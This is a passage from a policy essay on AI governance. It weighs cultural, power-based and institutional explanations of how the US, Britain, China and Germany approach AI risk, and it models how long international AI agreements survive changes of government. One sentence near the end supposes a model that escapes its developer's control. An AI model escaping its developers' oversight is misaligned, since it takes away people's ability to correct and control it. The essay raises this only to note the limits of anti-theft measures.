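| United States | The market goes first and courts handle complaints | A voluntary accord, with binding laws in some states | Fairly well, though Biden's order required reports from developers |
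| Britain | Experts judge case by case, within a framework set by law | An expert institute tests models by agreement with developers | Partly, because there are experts but no law |
| Germany | Detailed law settles matters in advance | Binding duties under EU law | Poorly, because the government resisted those duties |

Germany fits Jasanoff's account less well than its row suggests, because its government opposed binding duties on foundation models in 2023. If the German public expected the law to settle matters in advance, its government should have supported those duties. Britain fits her account best, because a Conservative government built the expert institute and a Labour one kept it. An American law that required a licence before any frontier model's release would count against her account, as would a British decision to close the institute and leave testing to the market.

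Her account can also easily accommodate cases that seem not to fit it. Britain was at first almost as permissive as the United States on genetically modified crops, but it became cautious after 1996, when it emerged that government experts had wrongly said mad cow disease would not spread to people. Jasanoff sees the British style in the response, which was to appoint a broader advisory commission and hold a national debate. George W. Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research, contrary to the American preference for innovation, and she attributes this to his need to keep anti-abortion voters in his coalition. Both explanations are plausible, but if culture explains the cases that fit and electoral calculation explains the ones that don't, it is hard to say what would prove the theory wrong.

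Her definition of political culture includes habits, such as taking disputes to court, as well as formal ways of holding officials to account. Some of these are institutions that a legislature could change in a year, and they would count here as political causes rather than cultural ones.

### Strategic culture and China

Strategic culture is a set of beliefs about conflict that leaders take for granted. Johnston (2023), in *Caveat Emptor*, reduces it to three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. The highest answers to all three describe an extreme militarist, and the lowest describe an extreme pacifist. Leaders who answer differently should make different choices even when they face the same rival with the same weapons.

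Chinese officials describe their tradition as a peaceful one that discourages force and coercion. Ford (2016), in *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics*, disagrees and sees it as mainly realist, with leaders weighing drawbacks and opportunities. The classic test is Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (2020, first published in 1995), which looks for a consistent ranking of strategies in ancient Chinese military texts, then checks whether it matched the Ming dynasty's policy towards the Mongols between 1368 and 1644.

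According to The Strategy Bridge's *Relational Strategic Culture, Strategy-Making, and China*, Johnston found two strategic cultures. Leaders used an idealised one to justify their decisions in acceptable terms, but acted on the other, which he called "parabellum" after the Latin saying that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. The parabellum culture treats conflict as a normal part of relations between states and force as an effective way to deal with it.

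If China's leaders apply parabellum thinking to AI, they should speak of harmony while building as fast as they can, and accept limits only while they are the weaker side. If they follow the peaceful tradition, they should accept mutual restraint even when they are ahead. While China remains behind, both explanations predict roughly what it does now. If China accepted a binding limit after catching up, that would be strong evidence against parabellum. Refusing one then would be evidence against the peaceful tradition, though any government might refuse to give up a lead.

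Johnston's own findings make strategic culture a poor explanation of differences between governments. He concluded that countries' strategic cultures may differ less than proponents of the concept suppose. If Beijing and Washington both see the world as a contest of power, that could help explain why they compete over AI, but not why they take different positions on declarations.

Johnston identifies three outlooks in China today. The first is highly militaristic and draws on Maoist ideas of struggle. The second is ordinary power politics, which allows for some shared interests. The third holds that economic development is good for everyone and that international institutions will help contain conflict. China's support for a UN role in AI would suit the third, but a government with the second outlook might also support it to gain votes against a stronger rival.

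Johnston warns analysts not to assume that a rival must be their opposite, a mistake he thinks is especially common between Americans and Chinese. Hui, in *Confucian pacifism or Confucian Confusion*, adds that Chinese thought includes Legalist and military schools that favoured power and interest, so a scholar who attributes a policy to Confucian pacifism has to show how the idea shaped it. For AI, that would mean finding a decision that officials would have made differently if they had not held the idea.

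### American distrust of international authority

The last possible explanation is a long American reluctance to let international bodies make important decisions. Edward Luck traced this reluctance in *Mixed Messages* (1999) from the Senate's refusal to join the League of Nations to the end of the century. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not ratify it until 1988. It has never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, although presidents of both parties have asked the Senate to approve it.

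If this tradition shapes policy, Democrats and Republicans alike should refuse to put American AI companies under an international authority and should prefer promises and bilateral talks. The record so far is consistent with this. Trump attacked "globalist regulation," and Biden did not offer a binding international obligation either. Biden's understanding with Xi on nuclear weapons was not a treaty. This is weak evidence for an American trait, though, because China has not accepted a binding obligation to other countries on catastrophic AI risk either.

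The United States has also joined international agreements despite this tradition. The Senate approved the UN Charter in 1945 by 89 votes to 2. In 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. Congress then allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Distrust of outsiders affected the terms on which the United States joined, but did not keep it out. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into American AI laboratories would refute the strong version of the theory, in which Americans never accept such authority. The exemptions Congress demanded from that treaty would show how much distrust had still affected its terms, as the weaker version predicts.

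In 2005 the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik offered a different explanation of the American record on human rights treaties. As a superpower, the United States gives up more freedom than other states by accepting common rules, and as a stable democracy it gains less from outside guarantees of its citizens' rights. It also has a well-organised conservative minority, which can use the Senate's two-thirds rule to block a treaty. Of these causes, only the minority's beliefs are cultural in the ordinary sense, and they carry such weight because of a voting rule. If the Senate had needed only a simple majority, many of these treaties might have passed even if opinions were the same.

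### Three replies to the cultural objection

A constant culture cannot explain why a country's position reverses, but it could still affect how often its people elect a certain kind of government. The mediation objection rests only on this second possibility, so it survives, but it is very hard to test. In the invented example, a researcher would need about 23 governments from each people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in how they vote. With an election every four years, that is about 90 years of history for a single pair of countries. The record of AI diplomacy since 2023 includes only one or two changes of leader in most countries.

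The American elections also suggest that culture left much of the outcome undecided. Trump lost with 46.8% of the vote in 2020 and won with 49.8% in 2024. A cultural trait might explain why someone like him could win nearly half the vote, but whether he won in a given year probably depended more on inflation and the candidates. A researcher could still look for cultural effects across dozens of countries, provided that the measure of each country's values did not come from how it had voted.

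The second reply is that people who want opposite policies draw on the same tradition. In *Culture in Action*, Swidler (1986) compares culture to a tool kit of stories, habits and skills, from which people choose what suits the problem in front of them. She argues against the idea that culture works by giving people their ultimate aims. She points out that a reader of the Bible can find a passage to justify almost any act, and that proverbs tend to come in pairs that give opposite advice. People often call American individualism a value, but she argues that Americans use individualistic methods to pursue many ends, including building communities.

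Biden and Trump both appealed to national pride in American AI, Biden to support safety reporting and Trump to abolish it. People can also use nearly the same words to defend companies' freedom from the state or citizens' freedom from companies. Similarly, *Revising China's Strategic Culture* (2018) examines articles that Chinese officers and military scholars published between 1992 and early 2016, and describes their use of ancient thinkers such as Sunzi as cherry-picking. If officials choose which parts of a tradition to quote after settling on a policy, the quotations are evidence of how they sell the policy, not of why they adopted it.

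The third reply is that people often fit cultural explanations to events afterwards. A commentator could attribute China's agreement to the Bletchley declaration to the Confucian ideal of harmony. If China had refused, the same commentator could have cited its memory of humiliation by foreign powers. Because the commentator could use tradition to explain either decision, China's agreement does not confirm that tradition influenced it.

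Researchers on strategic culture know this problem. Johnston says the earliest studies, from the 1970s and 1980s, counted everything as strategic culture, so they could not be proved wrong. Kuznar (2023) tries to avoid this circularity by including only traditional and repeated behaviour in the definition. Whether that culture influences a particular decision remains a question to test, and material concerns may override it altogether. A fair test for AI would need a different written prediction for each tradition before the next summit. Jasanoff's three styles come closest to this, and their mixed result is more informative than explanations written after the event.

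### Culture as a limit on what governments will accept

These replies are effective against the claim that culture decides a government's position, but much less so against the more modest claim that culture limits the range of positions a government might take and the form of cooperation it will accept.

Swidler's argument supports the modest version. She thinks ways of acting outlast the aims they once served. Her main example is the Protestant habit of self-discipline and anxious self-examination, which survived long after most people had stopped looking for signs that God had chosen them for salvation. Although a culture offers many tools, the supply is limited, and people more easily adopt a course of action for which they already have the skills and habits.

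Successive governments of the same country may disagree about the danger of AI and still use the same policy instruments. Britain has relied on expert testing under two parties, and American governments of both parties have relied on executive action and on international understandings that need no Senate vote. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that national definitions of AI safety reflect political values, and that China more explicitly defines the risks in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. China still took part in the first two AI safety summits, though its different idea of safety may have affected what it wanted from them.

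The doctoral thesis *Reconceptualising strategic culture as a focal point* suggests how culture could shape a government's position without overriding its interests. It borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people settle on because it stands out to them. Two governments might cooperate because both have an interest in warning each other of AI accidents, and they could do so through a hotline, a UN office or a shared laboratory. If these would serve them about equally well, each government will probably favour the kind of arrangement it already knows, so culture would help to explain how they cooperate.

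The record of signatures since 2023 could easily fail to show a limit of this kind, because signing is only the second of the four steps of support for cooperation. Suppose one country alternates between the first and second steps as its governments change, while another alternates between the third and fourth. On the full scale, 80% of the variation is between the two countries. If a researcher records only whether each country signed, the first country scores 0, 1, 0, 1, the second scores 1 every time, and the between-country share falls to 33%. The low shares in the real record are therefore poor evidence that no country has a fixed limit, since they mostly reflect how governments move below any such limit.

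The limit would be visible at the fourth step, a binding duty to other governments. Positions on this step have hardly changed. The EU's members have accepted such a duty, and the United States, Britain and China have not, whoever was in office. A cultural explanation depends on this kind of stability. But the EU's members accepted the duty through institutions they had joined long before, and the United States and China are the two strongest powers in AI. The stability might therefore come from institutions or power just as well as from culture.

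### Telling a cultural limit from a limit set by power

A powerful state may refuse a binding duty because it would give up more than others, so C is high. It would probably accept if the danger grew or the duty required it to give up less. A refusal based on a cultural limit is probably less sensitive to such changes, and officials may never consider crossing that limit. The two explanations therefore predict different behavior in at least four situations.

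| Situation | If culture sets the limit | If power sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A country becomes much stronger or weaker | Its limit stays where it was for a generation or more | Its limit moves with its strength |
| Two countries have similar cultures but unequal power | They refuse the same duties | The weaker one accepts duties that the stronger one refuses |
| A duty becomes much cheaper or the danger much greater | The government still refuses | The government accepts |
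| Officials list their options in private | A binding duty is missing, or they reject it on principle | They work out its cost and reject it for that reason |

Older treaties allow a rough version of the second test. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all joined the International Criminal Court and the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China, Russia and India joined neither. This pattern favours power over culture as an explanation, because the countries culturally closest to the United States joined, while the four that stayed out have little in common except size and military strength. Power cannot explain why China ratified the Law of the Sea Convention and the United States did not, but the Senate's requirement of a two-thirds vote for treaties might. A full test would therefore have to separate institutions from both power and culture.

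Robert Kagan argued in *Of Paradise and Power* (2003) that the first test also favours power as the explanation. When the United States was weak, its leaders appealed to international law while Europe's great powers relied on force, and the two sides swapped views as the balance of power reversed. That took well over a century, so their cultures could have changed too. The landmine treaty is a faster example. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from it within a few years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because the threat to them had grown, and there is no sign that their moral traditions had changed.

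For AI, the most useful evidence would come from middle powers. If Britain, Canada and Australia accepted international inspection of their AI developers while the United States refused, power would be the better explanation of the American refusal. If all four refused while Japan and South Korea accepted, shared culture would be a much more likely explanation. China's rise offers another test. If China favors UN authority over AI because it is weaker, its enthusiasm should fade as it catches up.

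The incidents in the summer of 2026 were a weak test of whether a government changes its position when the drawbacks of doing so shrink. The Trump administration still accepted no binding duty after them. A cultural limit would explain this, but so would drawbacks that were still too great.

Governments' private option papers would be the most direct evidence of cultural influence. Johnston suggests looking for arguments that are consistently missing from what a government's officials write, because these omissions show what the officials take for granted. If American officials under both parties had never even assessed what the country would give up under a binding AI treaty, that would be hard to explain by power alone, since careful leaders of a great power would at least want to know. Governments usually keep such papers secret for decades.

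## How long cooperation lasts when governments change

If a country's position on AI risk depends on who governs it, every agreement it joins is at risk when its government next changes. A simple model shows how large that risk could be. Its inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real country.

Suppose that a country has a 25% chance of getting a new government in any year, and that a new government has a 40% chance of withdrawing from an agreement its predecessor made. The country then leaves with a probability of 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%, a year. An agreement between two such countries lasts four years only if both stay in every year, so its chance of survival is

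0.9^(2 × 4) = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

The next table varies the number of parties and the chance that a new government withdraws. That chance should fall as leaving becomes more difficult or damaging, for example if it requires a vote in the legislature or would anger an important ally.

| Parties | New governments withdraw 40% of the time | 20% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 66% | 82% |
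| 5 | 12% | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 13% | 36% |

A ten-party agreement that is costly to leave survives almost as often as a two-party agreement that is cheap to leave (36% against 43%).

The table counts an agreement as over when any member leaves. This suits a hotline between two capitals, but a larger group can often continue without some of its members. If a group of ten needs only five members to continue, it has a 91% chance of lasting four years, even when each member leaves at the original rate of 10% a year. If it also needs one particular member, its chance can't be higher than 66%, which is that member's chance of staying. The United States is close to being such a member for AI, because most frontier developers are based there.

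Real changes of government are less regular than those in the model. Trump cannot be elected again, so the United States is due to have a new president in January 2029, whatever the average rate. No election can remove China's government. If only the United States could leave a two-party agreement, with a 10% chance of doing so each year, the agreement would have a 66% chance of lasting four years. Governments also change their minds between elections. If each of the two parties has a further 5% chance each year of leaving for that reason, the original 43% chance of the agreement lasting four years falls to 29%. One country's exit can also make the next one easier, so departures are not independent.

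### How different commitments end

The chance of withdrawal depends partly on what a new government has to do in order to withdraw.

| Form of commitment | Example in AI | How it usually ends | What a new government must do to end its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | A successor stops repeating it | Nothing |
| Memorandum between institutes | Britain and Canada | It expires, or staff stop acting on it | Instruct one agency |
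| Treaty | Council of Europe AI convention | A party gives notice, or too few states ever ratify | Announce its withdrawal in writing |
| Standing body | The network of AI safety institutes | Members stop paying or attending, or change its purpose | Stay away |
| Technical working link | British tests of American models | Someone cuts off access, or the staff leave | Tell an agency or a company to stop |

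Of these forms of cooperation, only a treaty normally requires a government to withdraw publicly. The others can lapse without an announcement, so outsiders may not know whether they are still in force.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* distinguishes coordination, in which governments agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Its example of coordination is the Seoul ministerial statement, and its example of collaboration is a joint test by the British and American institutes. Collaboration leaves more in place when ministers change, including shared methods and staff who know each other, but it is also easier to interrupt because it needs regular access to people, computers and models.

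A new government can also rewrite an arrangement instead of ending it. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the American institute signed non-binding memoranda with the two companies in August 2024, giving it access to their models before release. The Trump administration kept this kind of testing. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the institute's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to match the administration's directives. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

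### The network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, 16 days after Trump's election. According to its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the network aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce the harm.

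In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

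All ten members, including the United States, were still listed when the network met in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members had finished their first joint guidance, which is for outside organisations that test AI models. The guidance covers how to decide what a test is for, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records.

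If each member had a 10% chance of leaving each year, there would be only a 17% chance that all ten stayed for those 20 months. If the yearly chance were 2.5%, that figure would be 66%. The network's record is therefore modest evidence that new governments rarely leave a body like this one, which costs little and imposes no rules.

It kept its members partly by narrowing its purpose, a change that membership records alone would not show. Its founding mission included suggesting solutions, but neither its new name nor the 2026 guidance mentions them. Good measurement is still necessary for judging catastrophic risk, and guidance on drawing out a model's abilities is useful for anyone testing whether the model could help build a weapon.

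### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, 65 days before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and an official Chinese summary both mentioned this, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), but it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. The statement created no meetings, inspections or staff for Trump to cancel.

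Neither government appears to have renounced it. In 2025 both declined to support the UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, but they may have objected more to the UN's involvement than to the principle. Outsiders can't tell whether either country is keeping its word, because they can't see how the two countries use AI in their nuclear command systems.

In November 2026 Trump and Xi reached their broader understanding on military AI. The 2024 promise may have survived a change of president, or it may have lapsed and the two leaders started again. Either way, the newer version is less secure. Both governments put the 2024 promise in writing, but only an American official has described the 2026 version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

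Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Good relations that depend on the two men are a poor basis for an agreement meant to outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, counting the EU as one, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The United States and Britain signed on the first day, and neither has withdrawn its signature. Ten of the signatories, including Canada, Japan and Switzerland, signed after Trump returned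 to office.

More than two years after it opened for signature, the convention is not yet binding. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least four more ratifications are needed, three of them from member states.

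The American signature has outlasted the Biden administration, but this is weak evidence that cooperation will last. A state that has signed but not ratified has hardly any obligations, so the Trump administration can leave the signature in place and ignore the treaty. A treaty's main advantage over a memorandum is that it is harder to leave, but this applies only once the treaty is in force. Until then, a new government can stop a treaty simply by not pursuing it.

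The convention would also do little about catastrophic risk. It is mainly about human rights and democracy, it exempts national security, and it lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will meet its obligations on companies through its existing AI Act.

### The British and American institutes

The British and American institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024, when Sunak and Biden were in office. They planned to run at least one joint test of a publicly available model and to look into exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. By that August they also planned to work together on the safety feedback they gave OpenAI and Anthropic.

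Cooperation continued after the government changed in each country. Both institutes stayed in the international network, and the British one kept testing American models before their release. The serious interruption came in September 2026, and no election in either country explains it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of that month without giving the British institute access. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, an American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British institute's statement that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

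Washington had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Military cooperation seems to have continued throughout. On 23 September, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a new partnership between the two defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems.

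The link broke and was repaired within about six weeks under the same two governments. Elections are only one threat to cooperation, and perhaps not the largest for an arrangement that depends on voluntary access to another country's technology.

Britain has meanwhile built ties elsewhere. It signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026. In October it renewed a 2024 partnership with Canada that covers information on frontier risks, possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Canadian memorandum had by then survived changes of prime minister in both countries. But neither Australia nor Canada could replace the access to American models that Britain lost that September.

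### The Paris climate agreement as a comparison

The United States has joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Barack Obama brought the country into the agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate, so his successors could also leave or rejoin without asking it.

| Decision | President | Announced | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Trump | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2020 |
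| Return | Biden | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Leave | Trump | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

A notice period does much more to keep a country in an agreement than to keep it cooperating. The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took more than three years, because parties could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year. The United States therefore formally remained a party for almost all of Trump's first term. It was a party for about nine of the agreement's first ten years, from November 2016, but for more than half of those ten years it had a president who had announced that the country was leaving.

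The climate record also shows that the model's 40% is too high for most countries and too low for the United States. Both times a new American government inherited membership from the opposing party, it left. No other country followed the United States out after 2017, although many changed governments. Before his election, Jair Bolsonaro had threatened to take Brazil out, but he kept it in. An average over countries would hide that nearly all the risk came from the United States.

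The comparison fails on timing and on how much other countries can do without the United States. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, so a country that stays out of an agreement for four years can later make up for some of the delay. Frontier developers release several generations of models in four years, and a warning system set up after an accident is too late to help with it. The United States produces only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so the other parties can still act on most emissions without it. They could do much less about frontier AI because they would have no authority over most of the companies that build it.

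Two other differences from climate policy make AI cooperation look more likely to survive a change of government. American parties have been divided over climate change for decades, while Republican and Democratic voters are much closer on AI. A new president would also have less to gain by leaving an incident channel than by leaving the climate agreement, because the channel doesn't require changes across a whole economy.

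### Proposals to make agreements last

**Narrow scope.** GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that cooperation lasts longer when it is based on a few disasters that every power fears than when it is based on a comprehensive system of rules. It cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with practical measures and added to them. This fits the model, because a government has less reason to leave an agreement that restricts it less.

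But a narrow agreement may also achieve less. Suppose a narrow agreement would remove 10% of the risk and has an 82% chance of lasting four years, while a broader one would remove 30% and has a 43% chance. At the end of the fourth year, the expected reduction in risk is about 8% for the narrow agreement and 13% for the broad one, so the broad agreement is better if governments will sign it.

Chatham House doubts that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. A substantive and durable system of cooperation may therefore come only after a crisis. The incidents of summer 2026 tested this idea on a small scale and led to only modest agreements, though a worse accident could have a larger effect.

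A narrow agreement may not last, either. The Open Skies Treaty on observation flights was limited and technical, and the Senate had approved it. Trump still withdrew the United States in 2020, accusing Russia of violations. Biden chose not to rejoin, and Russia left in 2021.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US–China incident channel would probably need its own technical staff. He thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that how long it lasted would depend on protecting sensitive information. A government that reports an accident also reveals a weakness, and it will stop reporting if its rival exploits that weakness.

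Specialists can keep routine contacts going while leaders quarrel, but they can't overrule them. The British institute said in September 2026 that it was in daily conversation with developers, including Anthropic, but a minister still had to lobby to restore its access. Specialists also need funding. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

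**Legislation.** A law can make it harder to leave an agreement. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled whether that limit is constitutional, but a president who ignored it would at least face a public fight. Congress could protect an incident channel in the same way, or require developers to report accidents to the government so that the government has information to share through the channel.

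Trump's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to Rozen. If that duty rests only on presidential authority, the next president can drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement. Passing a law instead is difficult because 41 senators can block most bills. Even if a law keeps an institution in place, a reluctant government may not use it.

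An agreement should last longest if each country would lose by leaving, whoever governs. For example, American and Russian crews continued to share the International Space Station after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, partly because each country's section depended on the other's.

The Trump administration has used this approach in Pax Silica, a group it launched in 2025 to secure the supplies needed to build AI. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that members including Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration in November 2026 on protecting sensitive technology from theft and hostile acquisition. Chatham House describes the group as replacing shared values with shared interests, and cites the scholar Anton Leicht's view that such coalitions may eventually prove stronger.

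Pax Silica has not yet faced a change of American government, so it is unclear how long it would last. It is also aimed mainly at rivals. Better protection against theft could keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would not help with a model that escaped its developer's control. Governments can also disagree about what benefits them. Britain and the United States both gained from British testing, but for a few weeks the US government apparently thought it had more to gain by keeping the models in the country.

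### When a change of government restores cooperation

Elections can also bring a country back, as Biden's did with the climate agreement. The first model treated every departure as permanent. Suppose instead that a new government in an absent country rejoins 40% of the time, giving the country a 10% chance of returning each year. The chance that both parties to a two-party agreement are in it after four years is then 50% rather than 43%. After 20 years, it is about 26% rather than 1.5%.

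The figures are calculated as if returning were as easy as leaving, but rules that make leaving harder may also make returning harder. Biden could rejoin the Paris climate agreement within a month because he did not need the Senate's approval. In January 2026 Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Only members of the convention can join the Paris agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without another Senate vote.

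A new government also cannot rejoin an agreement that no longer exists. Biden could bring the United States back into the Paris climate agreement in 2021 because the other parties had kept it running. The network of AI institutes could probably keep running without the United States too, since Britain coordinates it and nine members would remain. An incident channel between two governments would stop working if either one withdrew.

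The next large proposal to face this problem will be the "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, wants the G20 to sign in November 2027. It would include independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If Trump refused to sign, his successor could join 14 months later, provided the other members had begun to carry it out by then. If Trump signed, his successor could abandon it. Britain's government could also change, since the country must hold a general election by August 2029.
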